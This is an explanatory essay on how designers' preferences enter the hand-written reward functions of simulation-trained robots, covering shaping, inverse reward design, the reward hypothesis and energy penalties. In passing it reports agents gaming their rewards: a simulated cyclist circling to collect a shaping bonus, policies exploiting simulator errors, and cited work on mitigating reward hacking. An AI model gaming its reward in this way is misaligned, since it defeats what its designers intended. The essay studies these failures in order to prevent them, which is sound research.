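# Human preferences in hand-designed reward functions for simulation-trained agents

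## How a reward function trains a robot or game player in simulation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula called the reward function scores what happened, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Combined with neural networks, the method produced superhuman players of arcade games in 2015, and a few years later it began to produce controllers that keep legged robots upright on rough ground. Much of this training happens inside a game or a physics simulator and uses no recordings of human behaviour. It still needs a reward function, and for robots, engineers usually write it themselves.

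### Policies, rewards and returns

The agent is the robot or game player that acts in the simulation. At every time step, its world is in some state. For a walking robot, the state includes the angle and speed of each joint, the tilt of the body and the ground underfoot. The agent receives an observation, usually only part of the state, and responds with an action. The policy is the trained controller that maps observations to actions, and today it is almost always a neural network. The world then moves to a new state, and the reward function assigns that time step a single number, the reward.

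In a typical case, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026, *Bridging the Gap*) trained simulated four-legged robots of the ANYmal family to walk at whatever speed an operator commands. The policy receives 235 numbers fifty times a second, including the body's velocity, the position and speed of twelve joints, the commanded velocity and 187 measurements of terrain height. It outputs a target position for each joint, which a simpler controller converts into motor torque.

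Games work the same way. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) describes the Atari 2600, an old console whose games became a standard test for learning programs. The agent picks one of up to 18 joystick events, an emulator updates the game, and the agent receives the screen and any reward. The reward comes from the game's score, though the usual software clips each reward to between −1 and 1.

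Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that a person sets to decide how much future rewards count. At fifty steps a second, the penalty for a stumble two seconds away counts at 37 percent of its full value if γ is 0.99, and at about 5 percent if γ is 0.97. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, found 0.97 helpful for plain walking at a commanded speed and 0.99 for copying a whole-body motion such as a dance. Castro points out that when the same algorithm runs with two discount factors, it is not clear which resulting policy is better.

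### The training loop

A physics simulator uses the robot's joints, masses and motors to compute where everything will be a few milliseconds later. *Isaac Lab* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes one cycle of NVIDIA's simulation software, which many robotics groups use. The software applies the policy's action to the simulated motors and advances the physics by several small steps. It then checks whether the robot has fallen or run out of time, either of which ends the attempt, and computes the reward. Finally, it resets any robot whose attempt has ended and returns a new observation to the policy.

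Thousands of simulated copies of the robot run at once on one graphics processor. In the runs of Sabatini and colleagues, 8,192 robots each took 24 steps, about half a second of walking, and the algorithm then updated the policy from those 196,608 samples. Eight hundred such rounds add up to about 36 days of simulated walking. Training became this fast around 2021. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) reports training an ANYmal policy for flat ground in under four minutes and one for uneven ground in twenty. It lists training times of 82 to 120 hours for earlier policies that also sensed the terrain. Seo and colleagues have since trained humanoids, which are harder to balance, in 15 minutes on a single graphics card.

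The reward changes the policy during the update. The policy includes some randomness, so the many robots try slightly different actions in similar situations. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the return from each state. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to a lower one. Proximal policy optimization, the usual algorithm for legged robots, works roughly this way. If the reward formula gives no credit for quiet footsteps, no update will favour them unless they happen to help with something that does earn reward.

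After training, the robot runs only the policy and no longer uses the reward function, so whatever the designer wanted must already be in the policy. The robot often could not compute the reward anyway. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that simulated rewards may rely on information, such as exact collisions, that the physical machine cannot supply.

### From the simulator to a physical robot

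Sim-to-real transfer means running a simulation-trained policy on a physical robot. Engineers train in simulation first because practice on hardware is slow and expensive, and because a half-trained policy falls over constantly. But no simulator is exact. Real motors lag behind their commands, batteries weaken under load, and feet slip in ways that simplified contact models don't capture. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting such errors, and that running it on a real machine can then endanger the robot and anyone nearby.

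One common remedy is domain randomization, in which the policy practises with thousands of varied simulated robots and floors instead of one of each. Chen, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *SLR*, varied the body's mass by 20 percent in either direction and the ground's friction coefficient between 0.2 and 2.75. They also changed the strength of the motors, delayed the commands and pushed the robot. A policy that earns a high return across all these variations cannot depend on any one set of values, and researchers hope the real robot will behave like one more variant. Their policy did transfer to a Unitree Go2, a small commercial four-legged robot, and succeeded in all ten trials in each of six outdoor settings, including stairs and a cobbled road.

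Researchers met the limits of randomization early. The technique began in 2017 with random textures and lighting for cameras and spread the next year to mass, friction and delay, according to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026). Also in 2018, a team working on four-legged robots had to improve their model of the motors before transfer succeeded. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, had a similar problem with the Unitree Go1, the predecessor of the Go2, and trained a small network on recorded joint data to imitate its motors. Randomization also covers only the parameters somebody selected, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, so a trial on the real robot is the only proper test.

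### The reward as a weighted sum

Walking at a commanded speed sounds like a single goal. But a formula that rewarded speed and nothing else would be just as satisfied with a robot that hopped or dragged a leg. Designers therefore add terms, and Sabatini and colleagues write the reward in the form that most of this work shares:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is a reward term, one component of the function. Each w is a weight that multiplies a term to set how much it counts relative to the others. A task term rewards doing the job, such as walking at the commanded speed, while a penalty is a negative term that discourages particular ways of doing it. The designer is the person or team that writes the function and sets its weights.

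How many terms a reward function needs is a matter of opinion, even among teams with roughly the same goal of a robot that goes where the operator tells it to. Rudin and colleagues used nine terms, Chen and colleagues twelve, and Dowdy and Chagas Vaz nineteen. Seo and colleagues report that reward functions for humanoids often have more than twenty, but they got robust walking from fewer than ten.

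### One time step worked by hand

Suppose the commanded forward speed is 1.0 metre per second and the robot is moving at 0.8. A common task term for speed is

exp(−(commanded speed − actual speed)² / 0.25)

The function exp(−x) equals 1 when x is 0 and falls smoothly towards 0 as x grows, so perfect tracking earns 1. Here the error is 0.2 and its square is 0.04. Dividing by 0.25 gives 0.16, and exp(−0.16) is about 0.85.

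Next comes a penalty on abrupt commands. The policy has just put out twelve joint targets that differ from the previous twelve, and the squares of the differences add up to 4. A penalty of 0.01 times that sum subtracts 0.04. With a weight of 1 on the tracking term, the reward for this fiftieth of a second is

1 × 0.85 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.81

A robot that received this reward at every step forever would have a return of about 81 at a discount factor of 0.99. Sabatini and colleagues use the same tolerance and two weights for ANYmal, and Chen and colleagues use them for the Go2, though both include other reward terms as well.

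A person chose the command, the tolerance of 0.25, the penalty and the penalty's weight. The command comes from an operator or, during training, from a range that the designer picked; Dowdy and Chagas Vaz drew forward speeds from −2 to 3 metres per second. The tolerance sets how much a given error reduces the reward. With a tolerance of 0.05, the same shortfall would have earned 0.45 instead of 0.85, and with 1.0, it would have earned 0.96. The laws of mechanics don't determine which value to use. The stated job doesn't require the penalty, since a jerky robot can also travel at 1.0 metre per second. But jerky motion may wear out the robot's gears, which is an engineering reason for the penalty and has little to do with taste.

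The weight sets how the reward trades smooth actions against accurate speed. At 0.01, a squared action change of 4 lowers the reward as much as letting the speed drift about 0.1 metre per second from a perfect match. At 0.1, it lowers the reward as much as a drift of about 0.36 metre per second, and the reward in the example falls to 0.45. The higher weight is plausible, since *PDM* (2026), which presents a method for training legged robots from examples of motion, puts a weight of 0.1 on the same squared change in its real-world experiments. The comparison is loose because a weight's effect depends on the other weights in its reward function.

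Dowdy and Chagas Vaz use the tracking error and the action change without squaring them. Their tracking term has a weight of 5, and their penalty is 1.5 times the size of the action change. If size means the ordinary length of the vector, the tracking reward at the same moment is 5 × exp(−0.2), or 4.09, and the penalty is 1.5 × 2, or 3.0. The penalty is therefore 73 percent of the tracking reward, compared with 5 percent in the first version. The two set-ups may scale their actions differently, so I would not rely on the exact ratio.

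The exact ratio is therefore not very reliable. Still, policies trained with each kind of reward function have walked on real Unitree robots, which suggests that designers have considerable freedom within the limits set by physics.

A trained robot's behaviour depends partly on the learning algorithm, not only on the preferences the designer wrote into the reward. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) used two algorithms to train a Go2 robot to stand and move on its hind legs, with the same training and deployment pipeline. On the physical robot, the policy from one algorithm held the posture for 20 seconds in seven of ten trials, and the policy from the other did so in four. Ten trials is a small sample, but the more successful algorithm also learned to stand much earlier in simulation.

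### Written rewards and learned ones

Other rewards come from data about people. In one approach, people look at two short clips, or two written answers, and pick the better one. Engineers fit a model to predict these choices and use its output as the reward. Companies train chatbots partly this way.

Demonstrations offer another route. *Isaac Lab* includes tools for imitation learning, as an alternative for tasks whose rewards are hard to design: a person steers the robot with a hand-held device or a headset, and the policy learns to copy the recordings. In its simplest form this needs no reward function. There are also mixtures, in which the policy earns reward for moving like an example. For jumping on two legs or climbing onto a box, the hand-written task terms in *PDM* state only the goal, and the examples supply the manner. For ordinary walking, the same work adds hand-written terms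 for foot clearance and for how long each foot stays on the ground. A preference about how to move can thus enter through recorded motion or through a line of code. (Since 2024 the author of that line has sometimes been a language model, as He and Xu describe.)

Human preferences are easy to see in ratings and demonstrations because somebody collected them. A hand-written reward function contains no data about anybody, which makes agents trained with one attractive to people who want AI systems that hold little information about humans. Yet Rudin and colleagues gave their robot extra reward for longer steps because the result was "more visually appealing", which is a judgment about looks. What do such choices reflect about the people who made them, and how much of that remains in the way the robot walks?

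## What it means for a reward term to encode and transmit a preference

Rudin and colleagues added their bonus for longer steps because they liked how the result looked. Someone who liked short, quick steps would have dropped the bonus or turned it into a penalty. The bonus may not be why the robot takes longer steps, since it might have taken them anyway to keep up with the commanded speed.

A reward term *encodes* a preference if a designer with other preferences, but the same robot and task, would have chosen a different formula or weight, or left the term out. A reward term *transmits* a preference if changing or removing the term changes the trained behaviour in the direction the preference implies. A noise penalty that stops a robot from moving changes its behaviour but does not transmit a preference for quiet walking.

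We can infer that a reward term encodes a preference when designers explain why they wrote it, or when different teams wrote different terms for the same robot and job. To test whether the term transmits that preference, researchers can run an ablation, in which they remove the term, retrain and compare the robots. One retraining is rarely enough, because training is partly random and two runs with the same reward can differ.

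The learning algorithm and the simulator also shape the policy. *RDA* (2026) makes this explicit in its formal account of reward design. The same penalty may therefore transmit a preference under one algorithm or simulator but not under another. It still encodes the same preference, because the designer's reasons for it don't change with the algorithm or simulator.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make a related distinction using terms from linguistics. They treat a reward as syntax, and a reward of 7 means nothing alone. The meaning of a reward function is a preference over ways of behaving, so two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behaviours in the same order. Every reward function therefore has a preference as its meaning, even a function that the engineer had no choice about. The definition of encoding used here is narrower, because it requires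 that another designer could have wanted something else.

### Four reasons for writing a term

People write reward terms to state the task, protect the hardware, make the motion look right, or make learning easier. Some of these reasons leave much more room for preference than others.

The definition of encoding holds the task fixed, so simply wanting a robot that walks doesn't count. The details of a task term can still encode a preference. For example, the tolerance in the speed-tracking formula does, because two people could reasonably disagree about it.

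Protecting hardware is sometimes purely an engineering problem. If a motor burns out above a certain torque, every competent designer will discourage that torque. But most wear is gradual, and how much of it an owner should accept in return for a faster robot is a matter of preference, even when the physics of how fast jerky commands wear down gears is known. A laboratory with three spare robots may well choose a smaller penalty than a laboratory with none.

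Terms about looks are the easiest case. Removing one breaks nothing, and a person with other tastes would write another.

Terms that make learning easier are the hardest to classify, because the designer may not care at all about what they reward. A parent who praises a child for holding a pencil correctly ultimately wants the child to learn to write. Similarly, the designer would happily delete the extra reward if the robot could learn without it.

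One line of code often serves several of these purposes. A penalty on abrupt commands reduces gear wear, makes the robot look calmer and may help sim-to-real transfer. Two designers can write the same line for different reasons, and a reader cannot infer the reason from a label such as "smoothness".

### A penalty too small to matter

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. A noisy route takes 4 steps and a quiet one takes 6. Without discounting, the noisy route returns 10 − 4 = 6 and the quiet one 10 − 6 = 4, so a robot that learns well takes the noisy route.

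The designer now subtracts a penalty p for each noisy step. The noisy route returns 6 − 4p, and the quiet route still returns 4. The robot switches to the quiet route when p is greater than 0.5, because 6 − 4p is then less than 4.

| Penalty per noisy step | Return, noisy route | Return, quiet route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | noisy |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 4 | noisy |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | tie |
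| 0.6 | 3.6 | 4 | quiet |
| 5 | −14 | 4 | quiet |

If a designer who minds noise gives the noise term a weight of 0.3, the robot behaves exactly as it would if the designer had never thought about noise. The term encodes the preference but does not transmit it to the robot's behavior. Above the threshold weight, the robot does become quiet, but its behavior doesn't reflect the strength of the preference. A designer who slightly dislikes noise (0.6) and one who can't bear it (5) end up with the same robot.

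The threshold of 0.5 depends on the rest of the set-up. Doubling the step penalty to make the robot hurry raises the threshold to 1, so an unchanged noise penalty of 0.6 stops working. If the quiet route takes only 5 steps, a noise penalty above 0.25 is enough. If there is no quiet route, no penalty can produce a quiet delivery, and a noise penalty above 1.5 makes the total reward for the trip negative, so a robot that can give up without penalty will do so.

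A reward term can also fail because learning is imperfect. At a penalty of 0.6, the quiet route scores only 0.4 higher than the noisy one. A robot that finds the noisy route early may rarely complete the six-step quiet route, and training can end before it learns that the quiet route scores higher.

A penalty usually changes walking more gradually than it changes a choice of routes. Let the reward for moving at speed v be −(v − 1)² − p·v², where the first term is highest at a speed of 1 and the second penalises speed itself. The best speed is 1/(1 + p), which is 0.91 for a penalty weight p of 0.1 and 0.77 for 0.3. Every positive weight lowers the best speed, but a very small one may produce a change too small to detect among the ordinary differences between training runs.

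### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

A robot rewarded only for reaching its goal may wander for a long time before it first gets there. Designers therefore add shaping, which is extra reward for intermediate progress. Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand, received reward for turning a block closer to its target position. Shaping can also produce behaviour that designers don't want. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

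The delivery robot would do something similar if it received 3 extra for each step towards the goal and nothing extra for a step back. Stepping forward and back would then earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the robot could repeat this forever.

Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

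F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor as in the return. Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back costs one. Over a whole run, the extra rewards add up to

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, as is every later term except the last, so after T steps the sum reduces to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return from that start therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

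Suppose γ is 1 and the delivery robot's potential is minus the number of steps left to the goal, which makes it −4 at the start and 0 at the goal. Each of the four steps on the noisy route earns a bonus of 1, for a total of 4. The first step of the quiet route loses 1 because it leads to a place five steps from the goal, and the next five steps earn 1 each, so the total is also 4. The noisy route now returns 10 instead of 6, and the quiet route returns 8 instead of 4. The gap is still 2, so a noise penalty still needs to exceed 0.5 to change the robot's choice. Stepping forward and back earns no net bonus and adds two steps.

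A potential can encode a preference that it cannot transmit. Suppose a designer who hates noise assigns a potential of −5 to every spot on the noisy route and 0 to the start and the goal. The robot loses 5 when it enters the noisy route and gains 5 when it leaves, so the two cancel. With perfect learning, the robot would be no quieter even if the potential were −500.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the conditions for this guarantee. Shaping must leave the task reward and the workings of the environment unchanged. In a task that goes on forever, the potential must be bounded. In a task that ends, the potential left at the end must not depend on what the robot did, and the usual way to ensure this is to set it to zero in every final state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement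 Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no later step subtracts what the last one added. If the quiet route ends at a different door with a potential of 3, it returns 7 against 6 for the other route, and the robot's choice flips. This mistake is easy to make with walking robots, whose attempts end when they fall or time runs out.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. An added reward that depends only on single transitions preserves the best policies in every possible environment only if it has this form, apart from rescaling or shifting the whole reward. Some other bonus may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer would need to know that environment to be sure.

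All of this concerns the best policy, which training does not always find. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora studies a simple learner that keeps a table with an estimated return for each action in each state. He shows that, with potential-based shaping, it makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose table starts out filled with the potentials. Shaping is thus a first guess about which states are good. With enough experience, the learner corrects a bad guess, but if training stops early, some of the guess may remain in the behaviour, including any preference the designer put into it. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks, which robots use, so the size of this effect has to be measured in experiments.

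*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based shaping in experiments with a humanoid robot. Potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally, but it was much less sensitive to changes in the weights of its terms. The paper also notes that robotics has mostly relied on ordinary shaping. The guarantee therefore does not cover most of the shaping terms in robot rewards, and a designer who adds one to speed up learning may also change what the robot finally does.

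### Reading the designer's wishes from the reward

If reward terms can fail to transmit what their designer wanted, the written reward is an unreliable record of the designer's preferences. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) calls the written reward a proxy and what the designer really wants the true reward. It proposes that a robot should treat the proxy only as evidence about the true reward, interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

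This requires a model of how designers write rewards. Let w* stand for the true weights and w̃ for the weights the designer wrote down. The model is

P(w̃ given w*) ∝ exp(β × the average true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment)

A designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour the designer values in the environment where they expect the robot to work. The number β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks a reward at random, and at very large β they almost never make a mistake. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights, given the reward the designer wrote.

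In the two-route example, suppose the designer chooses between noise penalties of 0.3 and 0.6, the robot always takes its best route, and β is 1. If the designer doesn't mind noise, the noisy route is worth 6 to them and the quiet one 4, so the model gives an 88 percent probability that they write 0.3. If they mind each noisy step as much as losing a whole point, the noisy route is worth 2 and the quiet one 4, and the probability falls to 12 percent. A robot that finds 0.3 in its reward should therefore favour the explanation that the designer doesn't mind noise by about 7 to 1. But if the designer only ever considered a building with no noisy route, both penalties would produce the same behaviour there, and the robot would learn nothing from the number about how much the designer minds noise.

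Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer has in mind a map of 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot then receives a map on which 5 percent of the squares are lava. The reward gives no useful information about lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through. The inverse-design robot infers that the training map could not have revealed the designer's view of lava, so it plans for the worst of the plausible weights and goes around.

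In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw each square as a list of 50 numbers. It still mostly avoided lava when the reward used those numbers directly. Results were worse for all methods when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target.

The tests involved no human designers. The researchers chose the proxies themselves, at random in the simpler versions, and they say that studies with people still need to be done. They also point out that a robot this cautious would avoid a pot of gold just as it would avoid lava. The experiments show that the inference works if designers make the kind of errors the model assumes, but they don't test whether designers actually make those errors.

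In ordinary training, without such caution, a missing term acts exactly like a term with a weight of zero. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that the agent is then indifferent to anything the designer left out by accident. The trained policy is the same whether people left out a term because they don't care, because the robot already behaved well without it, or because the matter never came up. In a simulator without sound, for instance, nobody has occasion to notice that a gait is loud.

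Later methods also treat a written reward as fallible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) collects human comparisons between the behaviour that a proxy produces and some reference behaviour, and corrects the proxy only where it scores bad steps too highly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against all the rewards that remain sufficiently correlated with the true one. According to the repair paper, designers normally train an agent, watch it, edit the reward and train again. This practice gives some support to the 2017 model, since people who edit until they like the behaviour will tend to end up with rewards that produce it.

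### What a single number can express

So far the designer's wishes have fitted into a reward, and the trouble has been in writing or reading it. Some wishes do not fit. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what this requires. They start from a designer who compares histories, meaning sequences of everything the designer observes, and gambles between histories. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

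- *Completeness.* Given any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* A designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence.* A designer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, whatever C is.
- *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
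- *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the preferences if and only if all five conditions hold. The theorem lets the discount factor vary from step to step, so the usual fixed discount is more restrictive.

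A simple preference can violate the last axiom. Suppose a robot passes people in two corridors, one after the other, and its designer wants it to keep to the same side in both, whether left or right. A reward for each step assigns one number to left and one to right in each corridor. The returns of the two consistent policies, left-left and right-right, add up to the sum of all four numbers, and so do the returns of the two inconsistent policies. The consistent policies therefore cannot both beat the inconsistent ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. A fixed discount changes the size of the numbers but not the argument. The designer can get around the problem by letting the reward depend on which side the robot used last, which amounts to adding a memory to the state.

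Strict priorities violate continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider a designer for whom any chance of a disaster, however small, outweighs every benefit. Suppose the noisy route is worth 2 points more than the quiet one but carries a small risk of injuring somebody, and an injury subtracts a million points. The robot will still take the noisy route if the risk is below two in a million. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but doesn't remove it. They propose a reward with two parts, in which the robot compares options on the second part only when they tie on the first.

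The practical importance of this example is debatable. If the smallest risk the robot can choose in its simulator is one in a thousand, any injury penalty above 2,000 has the same effect as strict priority. A designer who would accept no risk could hardly use the robot at all. The corridor example seems more relevant to robots, since it involves an ordinary preference and no extreme numbers.

Teams have a further problem, because the majority preferences of several reasonable people can form a cycle. Suppose one engineer ranks quiet above fast above smooth, a second ranks fast above smooth above quiet, and a third ranks smooth above quiet above fast. Two of the three prefer quiet to fast, two prefer fast to smooth, and two prefer smooth to quiet. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses a cycle with the same two-thirds majorities to show that no single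 reward can agree with all three comparisons. Any weights the team chooses will therefore go against at least one of its majorities.

A preference that fails the axioms can still be possible to satisfy. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves that an agent can act optimally for some preferences that no reward function captures. But designers who train robots with a weighted sum have to express the preference as a number, so they approximate it. The approximation can still encode the preference, since a designer with different preferences would have written a different one.

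### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Someone who watches the delivery robot take the noisy route can infer that its noise penalty is probably below 0.5. The penalty could be 0 or 0.4, or the term could even be a small bonus for noise. Multiplying every reward by ten or adding a potential-based shaping term wouldn't change the route either.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out the full extent of this ambiguity in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Even someone who knows every best action in every state can narrow the reward down only to the large family of rewards that make those same actions best. No amount of further observation in the same environment would narrow it further.

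An agent's mistakes can reveal more about its reward than perfect behaviour does. A robot might err in a regular way, choosing each route with a probability proportional to exp(return). With no noise penalty, it takes the noisy route 88 percent of the time. With a penalty of 0.4, the returns are 4.4 and 4, and the share falls to 60 percent. An observer who knew this rule could work out the penalty from the robot's choices. Skalse and colleagues show that even this observer could not detect potential-based shaping, or reward being moved between the possible outcomes of the same action while the average stays the same.

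The second kind matters when the environment changes. Suppose a reward adds 1 whenever a foot slips and subtracts 1 whenever it doesn't. In a simulator where feet slip on half of all steps, this term averages zero. If engineers then correct the simulator so that feet slip on one step in ten, the term averages −0.8 per step, and retraining may produce a robot that avoids walking. Similarly, the noise penalty of 0.4 doesn't affect the robot's choice of route while the quiet route takes 6 steps, but it determines that choice once somebody opens a door that shortens the quiet route to 5 steps and retrains the robot. A term that transmits no preference today can start transmitting one when another team copies the reward function for a new building or a new robot.

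It is thus hard to infer the reward from an agent's behaviour, and also hard to infer the designers' reasons from the reward. Even with the full code, a reader cannot tell whether a penalty on abrupt commands is meant to protect the gears or to improve how the walk looks. The designers' explanations help, and so does seeing what they do when circumstances change. If they switch to gears that hardly wear but keep the penalty at the same weight, protecting the gears was probably not their main reason.

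## Energy penalties and the gaits they produce

An energy penalty seems to depend less on the designer's taste than any other term in a walking robot's reward, because batteries run down and motors overheat whatever the designer prefers. Animals seem to save energy too. In 1981, Hoyt and Taylor compared the energy that horses use in different gaits. Walking, trotting and galloping each used the least energy over a different range of speeds, which would explain why a horse changes gait as it speeds up. If a robot that saves energy ends up moving like a horse, its gait may come from how four-legged bodies work and have little to do with the designer's preferences.

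But the designer still has to decide what to count as energy, and how much of everything else to give up for it.

### What counts as energy

The mechanical power of a joint is its torque multiplied by its turning speed. A motor that applies 10 newton metres of torque while the joint turns at 2 radians a second delivers 20 watts. If the joint turns against the torque, the motor is braking and its power is negative. A designer can get one number for the whole robot by adding the joint powers with their signs, adding their absolute values, or adding only the positive ones.

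Squared torque is roughly proportional to the heat an electric motor produces, even when nothing moves. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula that includes this heat. By that formula, a motionless joint loses about 0.2 watts when it holds 1 newton metre and about 0.8 watts when it holds 2.

Metabolic cost is the chemical energy an animal uses, which biologists can estimate from its oxygen consumption. Muscles, like motors, use energy to hold a load still. The cost of transport is energy use divided by body weight and distance, which lets researchers compare bodies of different sizes.

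Suppose a robot has just two joints:

| What the joints do | Signed power (W) | Absolute power (W) | Positive power (W) | Sum of squared torques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drives and one brakes, each with 10 N·m at 2 rad/s | 0 | 40 | 20 | 200 |
| Both hold 10 N·m without moving | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Both drive with 2 N·m at 10 rad/s | 40 | 40 | 40 | 8 |

A robot that stands with bent knees incurs no penalty under any of the power penalties but a large one under squared torque. Quick, light movements incur a small squared-torque penalty and a large power penalty. The choice of penalty therefore affects posture as well as battery life. As Aractingi and colleagues raised the weight of their penalty from 0 to 10, Solo12 walked about 2 centimetres taller, and they point out that straighter legs need less power.

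Designers have given engineering reasons for their choice of power measure. Penalizing signed power rewards braking, so a policy can exploit errors in the simulated contact with the ground. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) uses the absolute value to prevent this. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses the absolute value, because braking does not recharge the robot. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) adds a penalty on positive power only, since a humanoid has to brake to keep its torso steady.

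### Walk, trot and bounce

The best-known experiment on energy and gait is that of Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*. They trained the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kilograms, with a reward of three parts:

r = r_forward + 0.04 × r_energy + r_alive

r_forward = −20 × |forward speed − target speed| − (sideways speed)² − (turning speed)²

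r_energy = −(sum over the 12 motors of torque × joint speed)

r_alive = 20 × target speed

The last part is a bonus for every time step on which the robot has not fallen. A robot that stands still loses 20 times the target speed in the first part and gets the same amount back in the last, so it earns zero. A robot that moves at exactly the target speed v earns 20v minus 0.04 times its power. Power is energy per metre times speed, so this equals

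v × (20 − 0.04 × energy per metre)

Walking therefore earns more reward than standing as long as it uses less than 500 joules per metre. The trained robots used between 31 and 91, if the published figures are in joules, so the penalty took away only 6 to 18 percent of the bonus. During training, the robot first learned to stand still and then to walk.

Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds and did not specify any gait. At 0.375 metres per second the robot walked, putting its feet down one at a time. At 0.9 it trotted, with diagonally opposite feet landing together. At 1.5 it bounced: its four feet landed at about the same time and were all in the air for roughly half of each cycle. The physical robot used the same footfall sequences as the simulated one.

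| Gait | Energy per metre, learned policy | Energy per metre, model-based controller | Froude number, A1 | Froude number, sheep | Froude number, horses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 | 0.059 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 | 0.316 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 | 1.110 | 1.10 | 1.70 |

The model-based controller computes forces from a simplified model of the robot and follows a footfall pattern that people programmed. The learned policy used 65 percent less energy than this controller for walking and 47 percent less for trotting, but only 3 percent less for bouncing. The model-based controller is a fairly weak baseline because it does not optimize for energy use.

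The Froude number is v²/(gh), where v is speed, g is the acceleration of gravity and h is hip height. Animals of similar shape but different size tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The number depends only on speed and leg length, and the researchers chose the target speeds, so the match with sheep is less striking than it looks. The bouncing robot also overshot its target of 1.5 metres per second, reaching 1.71 on the real floor. At the target speed, its Froude number would have been about 0.85. The more interesting result is that the robot's gaits came in the same order as a sheep's, at roughly comparable speeds.

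When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term and retrained, every policy made the robot tap its feet rapidly on the ground, which can burn out real motors. One robot fell off the terrain after four seconds. This ablation shows that the term transmits a preference for economical movement.

They also tracked five quantities that other designers often penalise: torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and the size of the actions. All five fell during training, although none was in the reward. A single energy term may therefore produce much the same behaviour as five separate penalties, at least in simple walking.

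### Preferences hidden in the terrain and the training

Fu and colleagues left out the usual reward for lifting the feet, but they trained on bumpy ground. All ten attempts on flat ground produced unnatural, unstable gaits. A robot on a flat floor can save energy by barely lifting its feet, but on bumpy ground it does worse if it drags them. The terrain therefore expresses the designers' preference for higher steps, and someone who reads only the reward function will miss it.

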